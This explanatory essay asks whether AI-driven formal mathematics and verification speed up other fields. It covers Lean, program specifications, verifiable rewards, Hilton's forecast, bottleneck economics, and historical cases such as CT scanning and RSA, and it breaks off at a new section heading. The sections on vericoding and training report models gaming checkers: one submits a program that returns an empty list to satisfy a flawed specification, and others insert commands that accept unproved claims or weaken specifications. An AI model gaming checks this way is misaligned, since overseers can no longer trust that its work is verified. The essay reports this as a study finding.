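# Does progress in formal mathematics and verification speed up other fields?

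## What formal mathematics is, and three ways it could help other fields

Formal mathematics is mathematics written in a logical language so exact that a computer can check every step of an argument. Software for checking these arguments has existed since the late 1960s, but for most of that time few mathematicians used it, because writing a proof for a computer took far longer than writing one for a colleague. AI systems have reduced that time and now write formal proofs of research-level theorems. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that one such proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, fills roughly 17 million lines of code.

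Engineering, computing and much of natural science depend on mathematics, so one might expect faster progress in mathematics to speed them up. Whether it does is an empirical question. It is a confusing one because people who expect this often have quite different mechanisms in mind.

### Proofs on paper and proofs in code

An ordinary proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) a small example. He doesn't need a calculator to know that 131 times 137 isn't four million, because two odd numbers never multiply to an even one, and four million is even. This reasoning covers every pair of odd numbers, and nobody could check them all by multiplying.

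Proofs on paper skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, gives the example of the textbook proof that the square root of 2 is not a ratio of two whole numbers. The proof begins by writing the root as m/n, where m and n are not both even, but doesn't explain why this is allowed. A version he produced with the AI model Claude, which fills in such gaps so that a computer can check it, is 140 lines long.

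Gaps like these are mostly harmless in a short argument. But in Kontorovich's field, analytic number theory, proofs run to scores of pages, and one wrong minus sign can invalidate the main result. He also calculates that a machine that is right 99% of the time at each step has only a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 0.004%, of getting a proof with 1,000 independent steps right. The independence assumption is harsh, since a careful reasoner goes back and repairs mistakes, but long proofs do need something better than a low error rate. Readers can't catch every error either, because nobody can check every result they build on. Mathematicians therefore rely on authors they know and journals they trust, a habit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck".

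A proof assistant is software in which people, or AI systems, write formal proofs and have them checked. Lean is the one that AI developers use most. Its creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk on the system, uses an example that takes two lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line uses `def` to define `odd`. `(n : Nat)` means that n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). `Prop`, short for proposition, means that for each n, `odd n` is a statement, which may be true or false. The content of the definition follows `:=`. There, `∃ k` means "there is a k such that", and the rest is the equation n = 2k + 1.

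The second line is a theorem with its proof. `example` introduces a theorem that has no name, `odd 3` is the claim, and everything after `:=` is the proof. To prove that some k exists, it is enough to give one and show that it works, so the angle brackets hold a pair. The `1` is the proposed k, and `by decide` makes Lean check by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the `1` were replaced with `2`, Lean would reject the line, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

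General theorems work the same way. To prove that the square of any odd number n = 2k + 1 is odd, one has to supply an integer m such that n² = 2m + 1. The integer m = 2k² + 2k works, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

Users of Lean rarely write out every logical step. They use tactics, small automated procedures that search for the steps, and increasingly they ask an AI system for the whole proof. Neither has to be reliable, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. The kernel is the only software that a user has to trust. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another, as the Hindustan Times explains, so users can check the same proof with more than one.

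The kernel does not detect wrong definitions. If someone had typed `n = 2 * k` in the first line above, Lean would certify that 4 is odd. The kernel also does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. Kontorovich's example for the Simons Foundation was 17 + 18 = 35, which Lean will certify.

People writing formal proofs build on existing ones instead of starting from bare axioms. Mathlib, the shared Lean library of definitions and proved theorems, already contains the irrationality of the square root of 2, so one citation can replace the 140 lines. In a later talk, in May 2026, de Moura said Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines. He estimated that it needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics. Kontorovich, who sits on the advisory board of Lean's developers, was much less optimistic in September 2025. He could not even formally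 state most of the theorems that interested him, and thought the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude before he could use them for research. The two views may be compatible, since one missing definition can block a whole subject, and proofs require far more than definitions. Kontorovich's remedy is autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical writing into a proof assistant's language. He argues that without it, mathematicians produce new mathematics faster than anyone can formalize it.

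### A program with a proof attached

Lean can describe programs as well as numbers, and de Moura first built it with software in mind. Formal verification means proving that a program or circuit design meets a stated specification. Testing tries only some of the possible inputs, so it can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain.

Sorting is the standard classroom example of program verification. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations*, verifies a program of a few lines. The program takes the first number off a list, sorts the rest by the same method, and puts the number back in front of the first entry that is at least as large. Given 3, 1, 2, it removes the 3, sorts the rest into 1, 2, and puts the 3 at the end because neither entry is as large.

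What would it mean for this program to be correct? The specification has two conditions: the output is in order, and the output is a rearrangement of the input. In Lean, with small changes to the version in the course notes *Specifications in Practice*, it looks like this:

```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ f xs ~ xs
```

Here f is any program that turns a list of numbers into a list of numbers. `∀ xs` means "for every list xs", `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each entry is no larger than any later one, `∧` means "and", and `~` means "is a rearrangement of". *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification as a statement about input and output only, not about how the program works, so a slow sorting program and a fast one can satisfy the same two lines.

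The proof for insertion sort needs two facts about a single insertion. Inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order, and it adds that number without losing or changing any other. The rest of the proof is by induction. The program sorts the empty list correctly, and if it sorts all lists of some length correctly, one more insertion correctly sorts any list one entry longer. The program therefore sorts lists of every length correctly.

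Now drop the second condition and require only that the output be in order. Consider a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no two entries in the wrong order, so the program meets the weakened specification, and the proof is easier than the one for insertion sort. The program is also useless, since it throws away all the data. (Keep the second condition and drop the first, and a program that hands back its input untouched will pass.)

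Something very similar has happened outside the classroom. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and had them write programs together with proofs. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. The intended condition was presumably that every number in the input should occur exactly once in the output. The formal version misplaced this condition, requiring that a number be in the output if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. An empty output meets that requirement because both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number. A model submitted a program that returns the empty list, and its proof passed the checker.

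The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions in Lean and two other verification languages, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications to be too weak and another 15% to be poor translations of the originals. The weakest possible specification has no content at all, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier for Java programs accepts that too.

No proof can close this gap, because a proof can't show that the formal statement matches what somebody wanted. An earlier edition of the sorting chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, recommends writing two different definitions of "in order" and proving them equivalent, which only raises confidence. De Moura expects AI to write the code, the proofs and even drafts of specifications, while people read the specification and confirm that it is what they meant. That takes a minute for sorting a list of numbers, but it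 can be the hardest part of the work for a real system.

### Why automatic checking suits AI training

A checker that takes almost no computing time to run is useful for training AI systems as well as for confirming that proofs are correct. Someone states a problem in Lean, the AI system generates many attempted proofs, and the checker accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce attempts like the ones that succeeded. The cycle repeats on harder problems, with no human grader. This method is called reinforcement learning, and a training signal that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward.

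Google DeepMind's AlphaProof follows this pattern. Kontorovich describes it as an adaptation of AlphaZero, the company's earlier system that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaProof tries to prove a statement and its negation at the same time, so it can also disprove false guesses. When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, a language model proposes about 100 candidate answers. AlphaProof typically disproves about 98 of them quickly, then works on the rest.

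The online essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues from the example of games that relatively little research has been enough to produce AI that surpasses people where supervision has been easy and automatic. By contrast, feedback on running a small business is slow, expensive and hard to interpret. The essay says superhuman mathematics requires not only easy checking but also a varied supply of problems at finely graded difficulty and reliable translation from informal to formal language.

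But formal proof does not account for everything AI has achieved in mathematics. By Kontorovich's count, roughly half of the systems that claimed gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, worked purely in ordinary language. Replying to a commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, its author agreed that formalization had not driven the recent results, and guessed that known numerical answers and reference solutions mattered instead. Those are also verifiable rewards, but they are unavailable where no human knows the answer, which is where a proof checker should have its largest advantage.

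Training also pushes models to exploit any weakness in the checker. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, warns that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for several, such as inserting a command that tells the software to accept an unproved claim, or rewriting the specification so that every program satisfies it. Screening catches these tricks but not the empty list, which was a valid answer to a badly written question.

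### Three routes to other fields

A cascade is progress in mathematics or verification that causes progress in another field which would otherwise have come later or not at all. It can happen in three ways.

The most familiar way is for another field to apply a theorem or an algorithm. For example, if a mathematician finds a way to do some calculation in fewer steps, everyone whose programs do that calculation saves time. The proof must be right, but it needn't be formal. How much the result helps depends on whether anybody outside mathematics already needed it.

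Engineers and scientists can use proof software to check their own designs and derivations, as Microsoft does with Lean on its cryptographic library SymCrypt. This requires no interesting new theorems, and the mathematics in the proofs is often dull. The software helps by catching errors before they reach users, or by letting engineers make changes they would not risk if they could not check them.

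Carry-over of skill means that an AI system trained on mathematics becomes better at other tasks, such as programming or planning an experiment, even if those tasks use no theorems or proof checkers. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* considers this possible but doubts that the effect is large, because specialised mathematical ability seems to transfer little in people and machine learning systems generally transfer worse than people do. One commenter took nearly the opposite view, arguing that because proofs and programs correspond exactly in logic, a superhuman mathematician would be, almost by definition, a superhuman programmer. The correspondence is real, but it relates a program to a precise statement of what the program must do, and much of a programmer's work is finding out what that statement should be. Training experiments can test carry-over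 more directly than either argument.

Evidence for one route is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a verified cryptographic library doesn't show that physicists need more theorems, and a model that programs better after mathematical training may never have proved a theorem that anyone needed.

### Weak and strong claims, and how to test them

The weak claim is that some fields gain something from progress in formal mathematics, and the strong claim is that it greatly speeds up most fields. People easily go from accepting the weak claim to accepting the strong one, because every example of a field that gains something looks like the start of a much wider speedup.

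The same essay and its comments show how far apart the weak and strong claims are. Its author imagines an AI that can prove or refute, within a couple of hours, anything a human mathematician could have settled in ten years. Even then, he expects the large effects to be in mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, with cryptography, formal verification and programming languages perhaps the most consequential areas beyond them. He argues that in most experimental sciences, a lack of formal results is not the main thing slowing progress. This is the weak claim with some generous exceptions. A commenter replied that easy proof might create new ways of working. An industry that now builds and tests a prototype in six months for $50,000 might go through dozens a day by calculation, at around $1,000. Supporting the strong claim would require identifying many such industries,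 and the commenter said he did not know which they were.

Three questions help to sort the cases. The first is whether the gain would have come anyway. A cascade requires that it would have come later or not at all, which is the hardest thing to observe. It helps to know whether people in the field had tried and failed for years, or whether a rival group was weeks from the same result by other means. To test whether skill carries over from mathematics, the right comparison is a model that received the same amount of training on something else.

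A theorem that is first used sixty years after its proof has produced a cascade, but it is little help in predicting the next decade. We should measure the delay from the proof to the first working use, not to the first paper that mentions a possible application.

The size of the gain in practice also matters. Many theorems about algorithms are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the computation required grows as problems become very large. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 1,000,000 × n. The new method is asymptotically faster, but it is slower on every problem smaller than a million. For verified software, the practical gain is the harm that the excluded bugs would have caused, minus the labour of writing the specification and the proof.

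## Why faster mathematics might, or might not, speed up everything else

The case for a large cascade begins with how many fields state their theories in mathematics. A physicist who models heat spreading through metal and a bank that prices stock options solve nearly the same equation, so one advance in solving it helps both. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, opens with a story about how odd these connections can seem. A statistician shows a former classmate his paper on population trends, and the classmate asks about one of the symbols. It is π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. The classmate takes this for a joke, since a population surely has nothing to do with a circle. (The formula for the bell curve contains π, whatever the curve describes.)

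Theorems are also free to copy. Every laboratory that wants a better microscope has to buy one, but a theorem only has to be proved once. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that economists have treated basic research as non-rival since around 1960, and that later theories of economic growth depend on this idea. So if AI makes proofs easier to produce, the benefit should immediately reach every field that uses them.

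In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) says that he chooses problems for the science programme he leads at Google DeepMind by looking for "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose removal would make many later discoveries possible. His examples are particular problems that a particular field was stuck on, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Most open problems in mathematics are not holding up anyone outside it, even though mathematics as a whole can look like the root node of everything.

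National studies report very large figures for the economic value of mathematics. Collas cites one that credited the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of output and 4.2 million jobs in the UK in 2023, and another that put the share of French GDP affected by mathematics at 18%. He notes that these studies measure the activity that mathematics enables, not the value it produces. Most of that activity presumably uses old mathematics, and an economy that depends on old mathematics won't necessarily gain from new theorems.

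Results that are easy to copy also aren't necessarily easy to use. Collas cites a 2001 review by Salter and Martin, which found that the benefits of basic research spread mostly through trained people, new methods, professional networks and the ability to solve problems, rather than through published results. If so, producing many correct proofs that nobody is trained to read would bring much less benefit than the ease of copying them suggests.

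### Wigner's argument and the selection objection

The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the usefulness of mathematics in the natural sciences bordered on the mysterious. He argued that mathematicians choose their more advanced concepts mainly for the clever and beautiful arguments they allow, rather than for how well they describe the world. His main example was complex numbers, which include a square root of −1. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests them, yet physicists can hardly state the laws of quantum mechanics without them.

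Wigner's best evidence is the accuracy of mathematical theories in physics. Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4%, but it turned out to be accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. In quantum mechanics, Max Born noticed that Werner Heisenberg's rules for calculating with atomic quantities matched the rules for matrices, tables of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. Heisenberg's original rules made no sense for the helium atom, because they assumed a kind of periodic motion that its two electrons don't have. The matrix theory that grew out of them applied to helium anyway, and by the time Wigner wrote, calculations of helium's lowest energy level agreed with experiment to about one part in ten million.

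A standard reply is that the cases where mathematics succeeds in physics are a selected sample. Physicists keep working on problems where mathematics succeeds and leave the rest to other people, and plenty of mathematics is never used in physics. Given enough mathematics and enough problems, some of the mathematics will fit.

Wigner anticipates much of this. He grants that physics uses only a fraction of mathematical concepts, and that a physicist may reach for a familiar formula because he knows no other. But habit can't explain why a formula correctly predicts results far beyond the data it came from. This is a good answer to the charge that physicists merely impose mathematics on nature, but it doesn't address which problems physicists take on, and here Wigner concedes a lot. He says the laws of nature cover only a very small part of our knowledge of the inanimate world. Newton's laws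 describe how a planet moves once we know where it is and how fast it is going, but not why there is a planet there. They allow predictions only in exceptional circumstances, when we know everything relevant about the present. Engineers create such circumstances deliberately when they build machines, but a biologist studying a cell usually can't. Kohli likewise calls mathematics the language of physics and describes the language of biology as "far messier".

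Even if Wigner's argument is entirely right, it is weak grounds for expecting faster mathematics to speed up other fields. It concerns the fit between mathematical concepts and nature, and has little to do with how fast mathematicians prove theorems. In his quantum example, the matrices already existed, and someone had to recognise that they applied to the physics. A larger stock of mathematics makes such matches more likely, but it also gives physicists more to search through. How often and how quickly these matches have happened is a historical question.

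### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, a theoretical AI alignment researcher, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. He considered it a serious possibility that within four to eight years AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics, able to do ten years of a mathematician's work in a couple of hours. He thinks the same AI might still be worse than people at most white-collar jobs, and that this imbalance could last several years. In this scenario, world GDP growth would stay below 10% a year, which still allows for great upheaval.

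Hilton's forecast deliberately leaves out AI speeding up AI research, as well as any catastrophe or coordinated slowdown, because people discuss these widely elsewhere. He warns that varying one technology while holding so much else fixed probably makes for a poor overall prediction. But it makes the forecast useful here, because it comes close to isolating the effect of mathematics.

Mathematics would speed up first largely because its results can be checked automatically, as the previous section described. Hilton also thinks speeding it up would not be enormously expensive, because most of the infrastructure already exists. He doesn't expect a sudden jump, and thinks progress could even slow temporarily once models exhaust the problems that humans have already solved.

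He has several reasons to expect other work to lag. AI has improved more slowly at tasks where success is hard to check. Only some parts of programming are easy to check, and his impression is that most of the progress has come on those parts, with some transfer to the others. If AI remains poor at an economically important task for long enough, companies will pay to collect slow and expensive feedback from the real world, but setting this up could take years. He thinks a lag of two to five years or more is plausible.

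Hilton also extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, which he put at around 0.01% of world GDP at the time. If it grows tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it reaches about 1% by 2033. This is the weakest part of the case, because AI companies capture only some of the value they create, as he says, and eight-year extrapolations for a young industry can easily be several times too high or too low.

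He expects the gains to vary a lot between fields. He thinks the new AI would completely upend mathematics and the theoretical sciences closest to it, but progress on open problems there would still be uneven, since some are just out of reach and others may be impossible. Outside these fields he expects a "noticeable speed-up", with smaller gains in experimental physics and computational chemistry than in fields such as cryptography.

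Hilton expects much of the new mathematics to be too abstract to help most experimental sciences. He thinks their progress would depend more on better programming, robotics and AI that can handle loosely defined tasks. He gives no measurements to support this judgement. It is plausible for a biologist who spends most of the week growing cells, but testing it would require evidence from other sources on how laboratories spend their time.

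Hilton's own field, theoretical alignment research, is an intermediate case. It tries to find mathematical methods for making AI systems do what people intend. He says that AI was already helping him and expects superhuman mathematics to speed up the field's more mathematical parts significantly, but he thinks philosophical hurdles may remain. For example, someone has to define honesty for an AI system before anyone can prove that the system is honest. One commenter thought theorists prompting AI systems might be able to solve the alignment problem entirely over the next two or three years, but feared that humanity would fail to assign enough theorists to it.

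Hilton also expects that the science made possible by superhuman mathematics will favour defence over attack more than science usually does, and he gives formal verification as his example. Even so, he only mildly prefers work on mathematical AI to work on other AI capabilities.

### Cheap proof, new uses and good questions

The commenters who disagreed with Hilton did so in different directions. The commenter from the previous section who imagined industries replacing prototypes with calculation was invoking the Jevons effect, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. If stating a problem formally were enough to get it solved, people would state problems they now have no reason to state. In such industries, the present demand for proofs is a poor guide to demand at a thousandth of the price.

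Another commenter asked what people would do with Hilton's machine if they had it now at $1 per query. One person replied with suggestions they called speculation, including a theory of why deep learning works, better algorithms for training neural networks, and more tractable equations for the plasma in a fusion reactor. The fusion example shows how the argument can go wrong, since proving that an equation has a well-behaved solution does not by itself calculate that solution.

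Someone else replied to the Jevons argument by rewriting its key sentence to be about protein structure prediction, though it was unclear whether they meant this as support or mockery. Kohli writes that finding one protein structure in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The database for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting these structures, now holds more than 200 million predictions, and he says over three million scientists have used it. This suggests that very cheap answers can create uses that hardly existed before. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements and does not produce proofs, so it gives no reason to think that mathematics will supply such answers.

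A different objection casts doubt on the gains even within mathematics. A commenter who had talked to mathematicians came away with the impression that the harder step is deciding what to prove, which is much harder to check than a proof. Collas, a mathematician, defends this view at length. Somebody has to decide which definitions are worth making before there can be theorems about them, and in August 2026 he thought no AI system yet did this, though he concedes that nothing we know of prevents one from learning to. Somebody must also read a new result, see where it fits and teach it to others. Collas argues that if AI speeds up only the production of proofs, the gap between what has been proved and what people understand will widen.

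He gives an example that involves no AI. In the 1970s the mathematician William Thurston proved so many striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. Thurston later insisted that plenty of good questions remained. He blamed the departures on a style of writing that newcomers found forbidding and on how little credit seemed to be left for anybody else. This is only one case, and AI tools can also explain results to newcomers, as Collas says, but it shows that proving more theorems per year need not make a field healthier.

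Perhaps the most important reply concerned the feedback that Hilton had set aside. One commenter expected that an AI system that was superhuman at every task that is easy to check would also speed up AI research substantially. The commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering might triple the speed of AI progress, though this would also require some ability at less formal tasks. On this view, the lopsided period could be short. But the cause would be AI systems' skill at programming, whether that skill carried over from mathematics or was trained separately, and the theorems themselves would contribute little.

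### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

We can make these disagreements more precise with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 30 of them proving things. If proof becomes instant and free, the project takes 70 days, so research goes 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. In general, if proof takes a share s of the time, then making it free speeds up research by a factor of

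```
1 / (1 − s)
```

If proof takes a fraction s of the total time and becomes k times faster, it then takes s/k of the original total, and the overall speedup is 1/(1 − s + s/k). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

| Share of time spent on proof | Proof 10 times faster | Proof free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
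| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The quality of the AI matters a great deal for the field in the last row, but hardly at all for the field in the first. In the first, going from a tenfold improvement to an infinite one adds only about half a percent, because nearly all the time goes on other work. This roughly matches Hilton's view, with mathematics near the bottom of the table and most experimental sciences near the top.

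The share s should include only the work that the AI takes over. If a group spends 30% of its time on mathematics, but half of that goes on deciding what to prove, then s is 15% and the group can speed up by at most a factor of 1.18. This accounts for the objection about choosing questions. Measuring s in working hours can also overstate the gain. If a theorist finishes a proof while a colleague's six-week experiment is still running, even an instant proof would not shorten the project.

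On the other hand, even a modest speedup adds up if it lasts. A field that permanently works 1.43 times as fast makes ten years of progress in seven.

### When mathematics can replace other work

The formula is based on the assumption that every project needs the same steps in the same amounts. According to the Jevons argument, this assumption is wrong, because if proofs became easy enough to produce, people would redesign their projects to use more of them and fewer prototypes.

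Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If mathematics becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people raise the ratio of mathematics to other work by about σ percent. A common way to build this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function. For research that uses an amount M of mathematics and an amount R of everything else, with a 30% weight on mathematics, output Y is

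```
Y = [0.3 × M^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.7 × R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))
```

Suppose M and R both start at 1, so that Y = 1, and R stays fixed. At σ = 0.5 both inner exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to 1/Y = 0.3/M + 0.7/R. As M grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This matches the result for the 100-day project, although the assumptions are different. At σ = 1 the formula involves dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches Y = M^0.3 × R^0.7. A hundredfold increase in mathematics then multiplies output by 100^0.3, or about 4, and output can keep growing without limit as M increases.

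| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the mathematics | Output with unlimited mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 | no limit |
| 2 | 13.7 | no limit |

The weight on mathematics is 30% in every row, so the results differ only because of σ. Two people could agree about how much mathematics a field uses today and how good AI will become, and still disagree tenfold about the result.

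σ surely differs between fields, so using a single value for all research would be a bad idea. Where engineers can describe a design completely, a calculation may replace a test, and σ could be above 1. For a clinical trial, σ must be close to 0, because a doctor can't learn from a theorem whether a new drug makes patients ill.

The result also depends on holding R fixed. If the people who used to do the mathematics could all do the other work equally well, R would rise to 1.43 and output at σ = 0.5 could reach 2.04. But a number theorist can't easily become a cell biologist, so the gain from moving people would probably be smaller.

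### What growth economists expect

Economists have asked the same question about AI and the whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) build on William Baumol, whose standard example was a string quartet. Factories became far more productive over two centuries, but the quartet still needed four musicians for the length of the piece, so live music became expensive compared with manufactured goods. Aghion and colleagues conclude that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good we become at everything else.

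Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attach numbers to this idea. They call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links, and work out what would happen if machines did some fixed set of tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

```
(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))
```

which gives the last column of the table above for σ below 1. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. They also suppose that AI takes over half of all paid labour, which they treat as a third of the economy, and performs it infinitely well. At their preferred σ of 0.3, GDP rises by slightly less than a fifth.

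The value of 0.3 is the average from a survey of studies on how easily businesses replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite newer studies that found values between 0.4 and 0.7, and argue that these are upper limits for substitution between individual tasks. But none of these studies measured substitution between proofs and other research work, so applying the figures to a laboratory is a guess.

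Their evidence from computers is more suggestive for mathematics, since computers have already made one kind of mathematical work almost free. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. Instead, the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones (2026) explains the intuition in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

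The history of growth is harder to interpret. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones notes that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, with no lasting acceleration. As he says, growth might have slowed without these inventions, so the steady rate doesn't show that they had no effect.

Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very quickly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out, so this caution does not come from doubts about AI itself. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to the weak-links assumption. In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) argued that production methods can change. When one sector becomes hugely productive, people have a strong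 incentive to substitute its output for whatever is still expensive, although he admits that code is unlikely to replace houses. Recorded music, for example, partly replaced live string quartets. If he is right, estimates of σ from past data are too low for a world where proofs cost almost nothing, but σ could take a long time to rise.

The French figure of 18% of GDP allows a crude check on the size of s. It should be much too high, because it covers far more than the cost of doing mathematics. If we put it into Jones and Tonetti's formula anyway, the one-off gain is 22% at σ = 0.5 and about 9% at σ = 0.3. This leaves out any effect on the pace of later discoveries, which is where people who expect a cascade see most of the benefit. To estimate that effect, we need the share of time that researchers in each field spend waiting for a proof or working on one. That share differs too much between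 fields for any single national figure to help.

That share also changes as AI improves at other things. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up research, which produces more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in the model reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Both projections depend on rough inputs, including estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT.

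The same thing can happen inside a single field. Suppose a field spends 5% of its time on proof, so that making proof instant today would speed it up by about 5%. If AI makes the other 95% of the work ten times faster but doesn't speed up proof, a project that took 100 days will take 14.5, including 5 days on proof. Making proof instant at that point would cut the project to 9.5 days, a 53% speedup.

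## The historical record of mathematics reaching other fields

Mathematicians often say that a theorem that is useless today may become useful in a hundred years. In *On the past and future of math*, Wu (2026) collects half a dozen famous cases that fit the saying and asks whether it is true in general or just an excuse that protects mathematicians' interests.

The reasons for the long delays matter as much as their length. A machine that proves theorems quickly would have helped physicists or engineers sooner if they were waiting for a proof, but not if they were waiting for a computer or a measuring instrument.

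### Three long delays

On a flat sheet of paper, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two nearby points: ds² = dx² + dy². On a curved surface the formula changes from place to place. On a globe, for example, a degree of longitude covers less ground near the poles than at the equator. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out how to do geometry on such surfaces, and in a lecture in 1854 Bernhard Riemann extended the method to spaces with any number of dimensions. Albert Einstein's general relativity, which he completed in 1915, describes gravity as curvature of this kind in four-dimensional spacetime. The delay was 61 years. (Wu counts from Nikolai Lobachevsky's first publication on non-Euclidean geometry in 1829, which makes it 86.)

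For most of those years, no theory of gravity needed Riemann's geometry. Einstein first needed special relativity, which he published in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski turned into a four-dimensional geometry in 1908. He also needed the idea, which he had in 1907, that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. He learned the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann in 1912. The two soon considered equations close to the final ones but rejected them, largely because Einstein thought they disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein also didn't know of a published mathematical identity that would have made his search easier. So at most eight years of the delay were spent trying to apply the mathematics to gravity, and none of that time was due to a missing proof.

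The second case is computed tomography (CT), which is used in medical scanners. Suppose four boxes in a square each contain a hidden number. The top row adds up to 5, the bottom row to 9, and each column to 7. Several sets of numbers fit these totals, but if we also know that the top left and bottom right boxes add up to 4, the only solution is 1 and 4 in the top row, with 6 and 3 in the bottom. Johann Radon proved a much more general result in 1917. If we know the totals along every straight line through an object, we can calculate what is at each point inside it. An X-ray beam shows how much the tissue along its path absorbs in total, so X-rays from many angles can produce a picture of a slice through a patient's head.

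Doctors in London scanned the first patient in 1971, 54 years after Radon's paper. The inventors of CT didn't get the idea from Radon, although Deloitte's *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK* (2013) repeats the usual account that his abstract idea later became the mathematical basis of the scanner. The physicist Allan Cormack worked out the mathematics himself, published it in 1963 and 1964, and learned about Radon's paper only years later. Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer who built the first scanner, used a method closer to the puzzle with the boxes, in which a computer adjusted the numbers until the totals came out right. His first laboratory scan took nine days of measurement and two and a half hours on a large computer. Nobody could have built a useful scanner in 1930, whatever mathematics they knew. If a cascade requires that the progress would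 otherwise have come later, Radon's theorem may not have produced one, at least for the first machines.

RSA, the encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, depends more clearly on old mathematics. It uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Wu dates the first systematic account of this arithmetic to Gauss's book of 1801, 176 years before RSA. RSA works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763.

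In a small example, the person who wants to receive secret messages publishes two numbers, 33 and 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33. Euler's theorem guarantees that the remainder is the original message, 4. An eavesdropper could find the secret power by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy here but appears to be infeasible when the two primes have hundreds of digits.

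Nobody before the computer age could have used public-key encryption for long messages, and few people would have wanted to, because governments could send a courier with a key. The need arose when strangers began to communicate over computer networks. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed publishing part of the key, and RSA followed within about a year. At the British signals agency GCHQ, James Ellis had raised the same problem in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the same solution as RSA in 1973, though the agency kept it secret until 1997. In both cases, researchers applied the centuries-old theorem within a few years of someone posing the problem.

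### A theorem made to order

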